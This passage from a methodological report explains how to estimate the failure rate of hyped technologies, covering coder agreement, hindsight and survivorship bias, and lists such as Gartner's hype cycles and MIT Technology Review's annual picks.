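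They agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%. Ana marked 70% as underdelivered and Ben 65%, so by chance they would both choose "underdelivered" in 0.70 × 0.65 = 45.5% of cases and both choose "delivered" in 0.30 × 0.35 = 10.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 56%, and

κ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.43

Researchers often call this level of agreement "moderate", although the label is only a convention. Ana's and Ben's failure rates are five percentage points apart, even though they disagree on a quarter of the technologies. Similar failure rates are therefore weak evidence that two coders applied the rules in the same way.

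High raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every technology on a list failed, because coders can reach it without agreeing on any of the successes. Suppose Ana and Ben each mark 36 of the 40 as underdelivered, but have no successes in common. They still agree on 32 technologies, or 80%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. On an ordinal scale, a weighted version is better because it penalises a disagreement between "true" and "false" more than one between "true" and "weakly true". Cohen's kappa also works for only two coders. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure of agreement that works with more coders, or when each has scored a different selection, as Armstrong's first group did.

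The coders should work separately and calculate agreement before they discuss the cases. A useful report gives the number of coders, the table of their verdicts, the raw agreement, kappa and the failure rate each coder found. It should also list the cases they disagreed about, because these often show which rules need rewriting. In Albright's study, the experts agreed most about clear forecasts, such as satellites that broadcast directly to homes, and least about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

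Armstrong published similar details for the 2019 predictions in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, which gives each statement's average rating, its standard deviation and the share of raters who could not decide. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". It averaged 0.97, so ratings were typically about one step from a statement's average. Raters were unanimous about only five statements. They marked all five false, and all five were about virtual reality, so one disappointing technology accounted for five failures.

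Coders can agree and still be wrong. Luu doubts that a crowd drawn largely from Less Wrong judges reliably, and a commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that raters might not know about the latest products. Arb offered readers $5 for each verdict their corrections changed, a cheap way to find errors that all the coders share.

### Substitutes, niches and harm

Some outcomes will divide even careful coders unless the codebook, the written rules for scoring, covers them.

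Sometimes a different technology meets the need that the promised one was supposed to meet. Kurzweil predicted that most computers would use carbon nanotube chips by 2019. Manufacturers stayed with silicon, and computers became much more powerful anyway, so the promise about nanotubes failed even though a promise of more powerful computers would have succeeded. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, whose predictions Luu also graded, relied on this difference when he argued that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone invented the internal combustion engine, because steam would have worked too.

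A coder should score the promise as broadly or as narrowly as the promoter stated it, and note any substitute that met the same need. Otherwise the coder could count almost any failure as a success. The futurist Patrick Dixon expected homes to have many phone lines by 2005 because lines were getting cheaper. A generous coder could say that Dixon was predicting more ways to communicate, which people did get from mobile phones and the internet. But anyone who had invested in phone lines because of the prediction would have lost money.

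Whether a niche product counts as widely used depends on who was supposed to use it. Kurzweil predicted that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be widely used by 2019. Luu marked this correct, but added that their use had simply continued to grow slowly. Armstrong's raters most often chose "true", but enough chose "weakly false" or "false" to bring the average to about 2.5, halfway between "weakly true" and "cannot decide". Hardly anyone in the general population has an implant, so a coder testing "widely used" should measure use among deaf people who could benefit from one. If the promoter named a larger market, the coder should keep to that market even if only a smaller group adopted the product.

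A technology can also work as promised but do harm. Vaclav Smil's *Invention and Innovation* (2023), a short history of failed inventions, makes such cases one of its three categories, each of which has three main examples.

| Smil's category | Examples | Did they underdeliver? |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomed at first, later unwanted | Leaded petrol, the insecticide DDT, CFC refrigerants | No, unless the promise included safety |
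| Expected to dominate, but did not | Airships, nuclear fission, supersonic airliners | Yes, if dominance was the promise |
| Still awaited | Travel in near-vacuum tubes, cereals that make their own nitrogen fertiliser, nuclear fusion | Yes, once the deadline or observation window has passed |

Leaded petrol stopped engines from knocking, as its makers had said it would, but it also poisoned people. It delivered if a coder scores the promise about engines, but failed if the coder scores the makers' assurances that it was safe. Recording harm in a separate column keeps the count of broken promises separate from a count of regrettable inventions, which would need a different denominator.

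The technologies in the second category are mostly partial successes. Nuclear reactors supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. If the promise was that they would supply half, a coder who scores the fraction delivered would give them 0.2, while one who compares them with the world before 1950 would record an enormous change. Scores for the third category depend on how long the coder is willing to wait. Smil has good reasons to call all nine inventions failures of some kind, but a coder who listed them all as underdelivering would be wrong about at least the first three, unless the promise being scored was that they were safe.

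## Hindsight and missing cases

Even with fair scoring rules, a failure rate will be wrong if the outcomes influenced which technologies got onto the list. Hindsight labelling means calling a technology hyped, or its promise unreasonable, because of how it turned out. Once people know that a technology failed, its original promise looks more foolish than it did at the time. They are also more likely to remember its promotion as hype, whereas they may remember equally loud promotion of a success as foresight, or forget it.

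### Why old promises look foolish

*What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), opens with old predictions that now seem funny. In 1966, for example, Time magazine forecast that all viral and bacterial diseases would be gone by 2000. The forecast was wrong, but today's readers can't easily judge how foolish it was because they know about HIV and COVID-19, which were unknown in 1966.

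The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read 150-word descriptions of real events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate. One group did not learn what had happened. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had occurred, which was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

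Among the English-speaking students, those who had read no outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like this one, and in all of them the students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. The description mentioned that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of importance, Hebrew-speaking students rated this fact 5.78 if they had read that the British won and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. Similarly, someone looking back at 3D television can see the awkward glasses as the obvious problem, but might hardly mention them if the technology had succeeded.

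Trying to ignore the outcome made little difference. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and then answered as they thought they would have without it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not read one. In the third, students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. The third task is closest to a coder's job of deciding what people could reasonably have believed when a company made its promise.

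Suppose that forty promises each had a 40% chance of coming true, and that 16 did. A coder defines a promise as exaggerated if its chance was below one in three, so none should qualify. But if hindsight shifts the coder's estimates by the average amount Fischhoff found, the 16 successes will seem to have had a chance of about 51%, and the 24 failures about 29%. The coder will then label all the failures as exaggerated and none of the successes. The failure rate for "exaggerated" promises will be 100%, although all forty were equally reasonable.

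The size of the effect is uncertain. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between the groups. Pooling all its comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's record of replications of Fischhoff also lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. But Pinto's study, like the Brazilian one, looked at symptoms of depression, and the two report their main result in nearly the same words, so they may not be independent.

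Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases, so one or two failures to find it are weak evidence that it does not exist. But the results vary too much for a coder to correct for the bias by subtracting 11 points from every judgement. Fischhoff's students were also judging wars, a riot and patients in therapy, and the figure may not be the same for televisions.

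### When promotion stops being called hype

The second step affects whether a technology gets onto the list. *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* observes that people accuse a scientific or engineering project of hype when it fails to meet expectations, and that the difference between an expectation and hype is often only in the framing. If the project had succeeded, people might have kept calling the same statements "expectations".

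In the 1980s, bankers thought it speculative and unrealistic to predict that cash machines would greatly change their industry. Within a decade, the machines were widespread. Someone listing hyped technologies today would probably not think of cash machines, though bankers at the time might well have listed them.

Fischhoff's experiments did not test this step. A researcher could test it by showing people old advertisements for unfamiliar products, telling half that the product succeeded and half that it failed, and asking everyone whether the advertisement was hype. If the people told that it failed said yes more often, the difference would show how much knowing the outcome affects the label.

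### Missing successes and missing failures

If people forget that successful technologies were hyped, the list will omit those technologies and the failure rate will be too high. Failures can also be missing, which makes the rate too low. A product that disappeared after two years may have left no company, no users and no entry in a history of technology. Omitting such products causes survivorship bias, the distortion that arises when a list includes only cases that lasted or that people still remember.

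A simple formula shows the combined effect. Let f be the true failure rate among hyped technologies, a the probability that a failure gets onto the list, and b the probability that a success does. The failures on the list then make up a share fa of all hyped technologies, and the successes make up (1 − f)b, so

observed failure rate = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

Suppose there were 100 hyped technologies and half of them failed. The table shows what two compilers might find.

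| How the compiler finds cases | a | b | Failures listed | Successes listed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks people to name hyped technologies | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Reads histories of important inventions | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 45 | 18% |

Both compilers could be honest and careful, yet their observed rates would be far from the true rate of 50%. The formula also covers the lists of pure flops and pure successes discussed at the start. If b is zero, the observed rate is 100% for any f above zero, and if a is zero, it is 0% for any f below one.

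The result depends only on the ratio of a to b, which is easier to see in terms of odds:

observed odds of failure = true odds of failure × (a / b)

In the first row, the true odds are 1 to 1 and a/b is 4, so the observed odds are 4 to 1, a failure rate of 80%. A list can therefore miss most cases and still be accurate. If a and b are both 0.1, the list misses nine-tenths of the technologies, but the observed rate will differ from the true rate only by chance. A list that includes every failure and half the successes is much more complete, but it would show a failure rate of 67% if the true rate were 50%.

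Gathering more cases in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the true rate. With 50 technologies and an observed rate of 80%, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. With 5,000 technologies and the same observed rate, it runs from about 79% to 81%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 50%.

A reader who can guess the ratio can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true failure rate. If failures were four times as likely as successes to get onto a list, an observed failure rate of 80% means a true rate of 50%. If they were half as likely, it means a true rate of 89%. Without some idea of whether failures or successes were easier to find, a reader can't tell whether the 80% is too high or too low.

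The ratio can also change over time, which creates false trends. People remember the flops of the 2010s better than those of the 1950s. Suppose that half of all hyped technologies failed in both decades and that successes from either decade had a 0.3 chance of getting onto the list. If the chance for failures was 0.1 for the 1950s and 0.6 for the 2010s, the failure rate on the list would be 25% for the 1950s and 67% for the 2010s. A critic might wrongly conclude that the technology industry had become much worse at keeping its promises.

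### What happens when failures are missing

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, examined the same problem in business in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Denrell points out that the companies people can observe are those that survived when many others did not, and that books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. People who study only these companies can draw false conclusions about good management.

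Denrell is especially concerned with risky practices. Suppose that 100 companies follow a cautious strategy and all earn a return of 5%. Another 100 follow a risky one, and half earn 25% while half lose 15%. Both strategies return 5% on average. But if the companies that lost money close down, an observer will see risky companies earning 25% and cautious ones earning 5%, and may recommend taking risks.

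Missing cases may also make bold promotion look better than it is. Anyone who studies technologies still in use can find founders who made wild promises, ignored their critics and were right, but founders who did the same and failed are harder to find. The surviving cases therefore cannot show that bold promises help a technology succeed, or that critics are usually wrong.

Failures can also disappear without a company closing. Stanford GSB (2004), an account of Denrell's work, explains that companies with unsuccessful strategies "either go out of business or change their approach", and that information about the strategy becomes scarce in both cases. A large company that quietly moves its engineers to another project may leave much less evidence than a bankrupt start-up, which leaves angry investors and some newspaper stories. A list built from memory will therefore probably contain too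 many start-ups and too few abandoned projects at large companies.

Defining hype by the amount of promotion reduces this problem. An invention that nobody heard of does not belong in H, however badly it failed. One that got heavy coverage must have left traces in the newspapers of the time, even if everyone has since forgotten it. Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample of major innovations left out such cases, but a newspaper search could have found them.

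### Early promises and literal scoring

Even a complete list can give a misleading failure rate if the coder misunderstands what early promises were for. In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) reviewed past expectations of how information and communication technology would affect traffic and transport. They describe seven features of such expectations that point to pitfalls or things forecasters neglected. According to van der Duin and colleagues, one of the paper's main conclusions is that people often overlook or misjudge the social changes a new technology requires. For instance, a forecast that home working will empty the roads can only come true if employers allow it and people don't use the time they save to drive somewhere else.

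Geels and Smit also argue that it is normal for sweeping promises to give way to more down-to-earth assessments as a technology develops. They reason that early promises help bring the technology about. Brown similarly argued that modest promises would not attract the investors a new biotechnology needs.

If Geels and Smit are right, a coder who scores the earliest claims literally will find that nearly everything failed, including technologies that became very useful. The failure rate will depend mostly on how early in each technology's life the coder looked. It would still be a fair measure of how far to believe the first claims about a new technology, but a poor guide to whether the technology will be worth having.

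Scoring the later, more sober claims brings survivorship bias back, because it leaves out technologies abandoned before anyone made such claims. Suppose promoters made sweeping promises about thirty technologies and three of the promises came true, a failure rate of 90%. Ten of the technologies were abandoned before anyone set a realistic target. The other twenty lasted long enough to get one, and eleven met it. The failure rate for realistic targets is therefore 9/20, or 45%. If the coder also counts the ten abandoned technologies as failures, the rate is 19/30, or 63%.

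The coder can avoid most of this trouble by comparing claims made at the same stage. They should compare a sweeping promise about a technology that hardly anyone uses yet with other such promises, and a sales target for next year with other short-term targets.

Geels and Smit's argument explains why promoters exaggerate, but a promise that wasn't kept is still broken. Promoters may use the argument as an excuse by saying that nobody should have taken the early promises literally, although some people did and spent money because of them.

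### Remedies and their limits

Simply telling coders to beware of hindsight does not work. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked in the past might help.

That is another reason to judge old promises only from documents of the time, and not from later interviews, even with people who were closely involved. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. An engineer who says "we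 all knew it would never work" may believe it, but the engineer's memos from the time are better evidence.

Using old documents does not remove hindsight bias if the coder knows the outcome when choosing which ones to read. Fischhoff's students thought different facts were important depending on who they believed had won, and a coder may likewise notice every early warning about a technology that failed. The historian R. H. Tawney, whom Fischhoff quotes, complained that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". A coder can reduce this bias by fixing search terms and dates beforehand and reading a random sample of the results.

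Another remedy is to use coders who do not know the outcome. One person collects the early documents and removes the product's name and anything written later. A second person judges how heavily companies promoted the product and whether the evidence supported their claims. A third person, the only one who needs to know what happened, scores the outcome.

Removing the names works best for obscure technologies. Most adults would recognise a description of the first iPhone or Google Glass even without the name. The project can ask coders afterwards which cases they recognised and report results separately for the cases they did not. But the unrecognised cases will mostly be less famous, and may have a different failure rate.

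Coders can also be influenced by what they know about other products. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people misremembered their own estimates after learning the true values for other things of the same kind. A coder who has never heard of a particular headset still knows how virtual reality fared in general. The people in the experiment also became better at estimating new cases, so part of the effect is a by-product of learning. It would be hard to find a coder who knows an industry well but does not know how it turned out.

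Neither remedy addresses missing cases. To include them, the compiler must choose a sampling frame, the source from which all cases are drawn, before scoring anything. The frame could be every new product that a certain magazine reviewed in 1995. The compiler then scores all of them, including those that nobody remembers and those that nobody would now call hyped.

Fixing the rules in advance does less than people sometimes claim. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, describes a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. Those who had preregistered their studies, by recording their questions and plans before seeing the results, found their results about as expected in hindsight as the others did (correlation −0.01). The study relied on self-reports and was not an experiment, but it gives no reason to think that a coder with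 a fixed plan will find old failures any less predictable. A fixed plan does prevent the coder from dropping or adding cases after seeing how they affect the failure rate.

Even a frame fixed in advance can be biased. If a compiler decides today to score every invention in a museum's collection, anyone can check the rule, but the curators chose most of the objects after learning which inventions mattered. The magazine from 1995 is better because its editors did not know what would succeed. However, they had their own tastes and advertisers, so the failure rate would apply only to the sort of product they liked to review. The compiler also knows a good deal about how the products of 1995 turned out before choosing the magazine, and could pick one that suits a particular conclusion.

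## Lists drawn up before the outcome was known

A list published in advance, like the magazine reviews of 1995, is the best available sampling frame because its makers could not know which entries would fail. Copies from the time include the flops as well as the successes, so a coder who scores every entry has a complete denominator.

The list makers' tastes still affect the failure rate, but a forecaster can accept this bias when the new technology is on the same list, because similar people chose it for similar reasons.

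Researchers and journalists have revisited three sources of this kind: promises in medical journals, charts from the consultancy Gartner, and a magazine's annual list of ten technologies.

### A hundred and one medical promises

The medical follow-up is the cleanest of the three. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, summarises a study that Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis published in 2003. They took 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals, that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. They then checked how far each technology had got by 2003, at least twenty years after the promise was made.

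They recorded several stages of progress, including whether anyone had published a randomised trial, which assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance. A coder can calculate a failure rate at each stage.

| What counts as delivery | Promises that got there | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A published randomised trial | 27 of 101 | 73% |
| A trial with a positive result | 19 of 101 | 81% |
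| Licensed clinical use | 5 of 101 | 95% |
| Wide clinical use | 1 of 101 | 99% |

In the articles, the scientists promised a major clinical use. The first two rows measure progress towards that use, and the last two come closest to measuring whether it was achieved.

Most of the failures happened early. Of the 100 technologies that did not reach wide use, 74 never had a published trial, 8 had one without a positive result, 14 had a positive trial but no licence, and 4 had a licence but few users. The 74 underdelivered, since patients got nothing from them, but nobody had shown that they didn't work. Ioannidis also describes a review of 1,026 stroke treatments tested on animals. The treatments later tested on people had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as the rest, so the lack of a human trial is weak evidence that a treatment didn't work.

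A positive trial is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The typical randomised trial had only 80 patients. Ioannidis gives an example where the odds that a treatment works are 1 to 10 before the trial, and the trial has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. A positive result from that trial has only a 28% chance of being true. This may partly explain why 14 of the 19 technologies with a positive trial never got a licence.

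Technologies were ten times as likely to reach human testing if the original article had an author from industry, and three times as likely if industry had supported the work. A forecaster judging a discovery that a drug company already backs should therefore expect a higher chance of a trial than the 27% in the table.

Some bias remains. The team decided about twenty years after publication which articles "clearly" made a promise, and by then they could have known how some of the treatments had turned out. Leading journals favor impressive findings, which may hold up less well than ordinary ones. The team counted published trials, so a company could have tested one of the 74 without publishing the result. The figures also cover only articles that made a promise, so they can't show whether making one goes with a higher or lower chance of clinical use.

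Chance adds less uncertainty than the choice of threshold. For licensed use, the 95% confidence interval around the 95% failure rate runs from about 89% to 98%. But the rate applies to laboratory discoveries not yet turned into products, so it would be a mistake to use it for a technology that already has customers.

### How Gartner's hype cycle works

Gartner has published its hype cycle every year since 1995, which makes it the obvious frame for anyone interested in computing. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a report for the company's clients, describe five phases:

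- The "technology trigger" is a breakthrough, demonstration or press release that attracts publicity, usually when only prototypes exist.
- At the "peak of inflated expectations", more and more small companies sell the technology, and larger firms start to consider it.
- In the "trough of disillusionment", the first products disappoint, the press turns against them, and suppliers merge or close.
- On the "slope of enlightenment", better products appear and firms learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this phase, often far fewer than 5% of potential customers have it.
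- The "plateau of productivity" begins when about 30% of the intended users have adopted the technology or are adopting it.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the Hype Cycle by consensus. According to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, they look at stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from clients. Linden and Fenn explain that hype largely determines the position in the early phases, while evidence of performance and adoption counts for more later. This is awkward for a coder because a move from the peak to the trough mainly reflects a change of opinion, while a move onto the plateau reflects a change in use.

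The 30% threshold is an advantage because it gives the coder a measure of delivery that Gartner chose before knowing the results. Gartner's estimates of how long a technology takes to go through the cycle vary more. Linden and Fenn expected five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one, and a decade or two for a slow one. A Gartner analyst later told The Irish Times that a cycle could last 10 to 30 years.

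### Entries that vanish

Gartner chooses the entries afresh each year. Its best-known chart, for emerging technologies, shows only a small selection of the technologies and frameworks Gartner profiles, which numbered about 2,000 for the 2025 edition. An entry can therefore disappear without having succeeded or failed. Analytics India Magazine noted that the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections), wearable devices and speech-to-speech translation were sliding towards the trough in 2015 and were missing in 2016. Gartner had expected the first two to need another five to ten years. The magazine suggested that the technologies had either broken through or lost their buzz.

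Linden and Fenn list several other things that can happen to an entry, and each of them causes a different problem for the coder.

| What happens to the entry | Example from 2003 | Problem for the coder |
|---|---|---|
| Other products absorb it | "Push" technology, which sends users information unasked | People use it without knowing the name |
| It splits into several ideas | Grid computing | One entry turns into two or more |
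| A rival overtakes it | Analogue high-definition television | Viewers still got high-definition television |
| It works, but too few people want it (a "ghost") | Video on demand | It may only be early |
| It keeps rising and falling (a "phoenix") | Artificial intelligence | The verdict depends on the year |

In 2003 Linden and Fenn counted video on demand among the technologies that had failed to deliver on their promises, though they acknowledged that such technologies sometimes return inside other products. Video on demand later succeeded under the name streaming, so a coder who looked only for the old name would wrongly record a failure.

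Gartner also renames entries. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) quotes the investor Michael Mullany, who found that brain–computer interfaces had also appeared on the chart as "human augmentation". General availability was still at least a decade away under either name.

The rule for vanished entries can matter more than any other coding decision. Suppose 100 technologies have appeared on the chart. Of these, 25 reached the plateau, Gartner marked 5 as obsolete, 60 vanished, and 10 are still on the chart, so the coder sets them aside as pending.

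| Rule for the 60 vanished entries | Failures | Cases | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 65 | 90 | 72% |
| Leave them out | 5 | 30 | 17% |
| Count them as successes | 5 | 90 | 6% |
| Look each one up (24 are in wide use, 36 are not) | 41 | 90 | 46% |

Only the last rule uses evidence about the vanished technologies themselves. It takes the most work, but a coder without time to trace all sixty can trace a random sample of twenty and apply the result to the rest.

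Successes can also enter the list late. David Gerard, a cryptocurrency critic who objects to promoters using the hype cycle as an excuse, points out that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, when the analysts could see that it was doing well. Such entries weaken the frame's main advantage, which is that its makers did not know the outcome. The coder should score only technologies that first appeared before the trough, and start each observation window in the year they first appeared.

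### How many technologies complete the cycle?

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies conform to the hype cycle. In December 2016, Mullany, then a venture capitalist, tested this against the old charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* because he had found no useful earlier check. The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became so common that people stopped noticing it, and "emergent computing", which people forgot. It also showed speech recognition as almost mature, but the technology needed decades more.

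Mullany concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He blamed hindsight and survivorship bias for people's belief in it. According to Wikipedia's article *Gartner hype cycle*, his review also showed that Gartner had failed to identify early on most of the important technologies adopted since 2000.

Mullany was the only coder, and readers soon disputed his verdicts. In *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, one commenter objected to the low score for podcasts, which were already in common use. Another pointed out that about 64 million gas and electricity meters communicated through mesh networks, in which devices pass data to one another. Promoters had expected neighbours to share internet connections that way, so whether mesh networking succeeded depends on whether the coder scores that promise or any use of the technology. A third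 complained that Mullany was tracking buzzwords instead of technologies.

A little earlier, the academics Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) had looked at the same question in *The hype cycle model*. They searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies in the company's reports. They suggested that researchers could study hype with existing models of how technologies develop instead of Gartner's cycle.

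*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, August 2024) extended Mullany's work by combining Gartner's data with the magazine's own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not come back.

The 80% of technologies that don't complete the cycle include some that succeeded, so the first figure does not imply an 80% failure rate. The Economist names several that spread without a slump, including cloud computing and solar power. The failure rate can be roughly bounded by combining the two estimates. Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies complete the cycle, and that these are the four in ten that recover from the trough. Then 50 entered the trough and 30 did not recover. The other 50 never had a slump, and the estimates do not show how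 many of them succeeded. The overall failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 30%, if all of them did, to 80%, if none did.

The six-in-ten figure is more useful because it bears on a question forecasters ask about a technology that has just disappointed people. But it has a censoring problem, since some technologies had only recently entered the trough by 2024, and the article acknowledges that some of those that had not recovered might do so later. It also quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who warns that it is hard to say anything definitive with "vibe-based data".

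### What happened to AI after August 2024

The Economist then applied its result to AI. Investors had begun to doubt that AI companies would be as profitable as they had hoped, and only about 5% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services. Technologists argued that every important technology goes through a trough. The Economist replied that most technologies do not follow that path, and that AI itself had gone through booms and slumps since the 1960s without reaching the end of the cycle. It advised readers to expect hot technologies to fade as easily as they arrive, but accepted that AI might still transform the world.

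Gartner saw a similar mood that month. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) reported that Gartner's new chart showed generative AI past the peak and heading downwards, four years after its first appearance. A presenter in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* also discussed generative AI under the heading of the trough and remarked that AI technologies were moving through the cycle quickly.

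More than a billion people now use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Anyone who classified generative AI as a flop in 2024 because it was entering the trough would have been wrong about both its abilities and its adoption. The article's doubts about profits are harder to judge, and investors still disagree about them. One recovery is consistent with the estimate, which implies that four in ten technologies come back.

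### Ten breakthroughs a year

MIT Technology Review published its first list of ten promising technologies in 2001. The editors choose the entries, a process that the magazine's *Other People's Breakthrough Technologies* (2013) calls long and involved. The lists are easier to use than Gartner's charts because each list's ten entries stay the same after publication.

The weakness of these lists is that their promises are vague. Thought Shrapnel (2018) quotes the magazine's explanation that a breakthrough is a technology, or a collection of them, that "will have a profound effect on our lives". Some picks are close to going on sale and others are far from wide use. The magazine gives no date for the effect and no measure of it, so the coder has to supply both. *techno-optimism and the flop*, an essay from 2025, considers which of the magazine's 240 picks up to then had improved the quality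 or length of people's lives, a standard Bill Gates had suggested. The full set of picks is the right denominator, but two coders could easily disagree about whether a technology has improved the quality of life.

Jeffrey Funk, the consultant who compared newer technologies with the dot-com winners, used revenue instead. Funk took the forty technologies picked in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, looked up each one's revenue, and sorted them by thresholds.

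The failure rate in a test like this depends heavily on the revenue threshold. Suppose that 20 of 40 picks earn at least $100 million a year, 10 earn at least $1 billion and 4 earn at least $10 billion. The failure rate is then 50%, 75% or 90%. The magazine set none of these thresholds; it promised a profound effect and did not mention sales. Some picks can't earn revenue under their own name. The 2018 list included "dueling neural networks", a technique in which two AI programs compete so that one learns to produce realistic images. Companies build such techniques into other products, and no sales figure measures what the technique contributed.

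Funk also compared the picks with successful technologies that the magazine had not picked. The comparison is unfair to the editors because Funk chose these technologies after they had succeeded. Almost any forecaster would look bad beside a list of winners compiled later. Suppose the editors had 1,000 technologies to choose from, 20 of which became enormous successes, and 4 of their 40 picks were among those 20. Their success rate would be 10%, five times the 2% expected from choosing at random, but they would still have missed 16 of the enormous successes.

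Some of the successes missing from the list may not have been eligible for it. The magazine wrote in 2013 that it picks specific technologies, not general trends such as the mobile internet and the cloud. A coder who counts cloud computing as a miss is penalising the editors for applying that rule.

It would be fairer to compare the picks with another list from the same year. In 2013 the consultancy McKinsey named twelve technologies it expected to be the most disruptive of the next decade. These did include the mobile internet and the cloud, but both were already large businesses by then. A list can score well by including technologies whose success is no longer in doubt, so the coder should also record how widely people used each technology when the list was published.

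Funk had published sceptical articles about technology for years. The biography on the COSM conference website lists *The Downside of Hype* (2020) and *Why ambitious predictions about A.I. are always wrong* (2021). A sceptic has less room for interpretation when using sales figures than when judging a technology "disappointing", but can still choose the thresholds and comparisons.

In January 2026 the magazine published an article by Fábio Duarte, who teaches at MIT, on why some of its breakthrough picks failed and how people might turn those failures into successes. MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops* says the article grew out of a course Duarte runs with James Scott. The magazine deserves some credit for printing it, since few forecasters publicise their misses. But like any list of flops, the article can't provide a base rate. To test one of the causes Duarte suggests, a researcher would have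 to check whether it was absent from the picks that succeeded.

### Is a place on a list the same as hype?

All three sources record that somebody thought a technology was promising, not that it was heavily promoted. The medical promises appeared in journals that few people outside science read. Some may have reached the newspapers, but the study did not select them for that. MIT Technology Review's picks include "AI for everybody" and "zero-carbon natural gas", which probably got very different amounts of attention.

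Linden and Fenn explain that each technology on Gartner's chart has its own scale, according to how important people think it is, so the chart doesn't directly measure hype. Their example is mesh networks, which mattered mainly to wireless companies and could sit at the very peak while getting less publicity than video on demand. They also describe technologies that skipped the peak altogether, such as text messaging, which people adopted "without much fanfare". A coder who treats every entry as heavily hyped will include some that excited hardly anyone.

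The coder therefore has to measure separately how heavily companies and the press promoted each entry up to the date of the list. Suppose a list has 100 entries and 45 failed. The coder counts newspaper articles and finds that 30 entries had heavy coverage. If 18 of those failed, the failure rate is 60% for the heavily promoted entries and 39% for the rest (27 of 70). The 45% for the whole list would be too low for a technology as famous as AI. But the 60% comes from only 30 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%, so it would help to combine several years of the same list.

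Counting articles will not reveal the technologies missing from the lists. Gartner writes for companies that buy computer systems, and MIT Technology Review looks for breakthroughs, so a heavily advertised toy or kitchen gadget may appear on neither list.

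## One list of ten technologies coded under several rules

MIT Technology Review published its first list of emerging technologies in its January/February 2001 issue. The list has only ten entries, so a coder can score them all, and enough time has passed to compare scores after about ten years with scores after almost 26.

*Plastic chips, brain machines* (Fried, 2000), a preview of the issue for the news site CNET, lists all ten entries. Five concern software and security: data mining, natural language processing, untangling code, digital rights management and biometrics. The other five are mainly hardware: brain-machine interfaces, flexible transistors, robot design, microphotonics and microfluidics. The magazine's headings match Fried's names.

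Northeastern University's *MIT Technology Review and Aspect-Oriented and Adaptive Programming* quotes the magazine's claim that all ten areas "will soon have a profound impact on the economy". David Rotman, then the magazine's deputy editor, told Fried that the editors wanted technologies that "over the next five years would begin to have a major impact". Two coders could disagree about when a major impact begins, so the promises scored here come from the articles on each technology, except those for digital rights management, biometrics, microphotonics and microfluidics, which come from Fried's summary of the articles.

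### The rules

A single coder classified the ten technologies for this report, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The coder already knew how most of the technologies had turned out, so hindsight may have affected both the rules and the verdicts.

Three rules vary:

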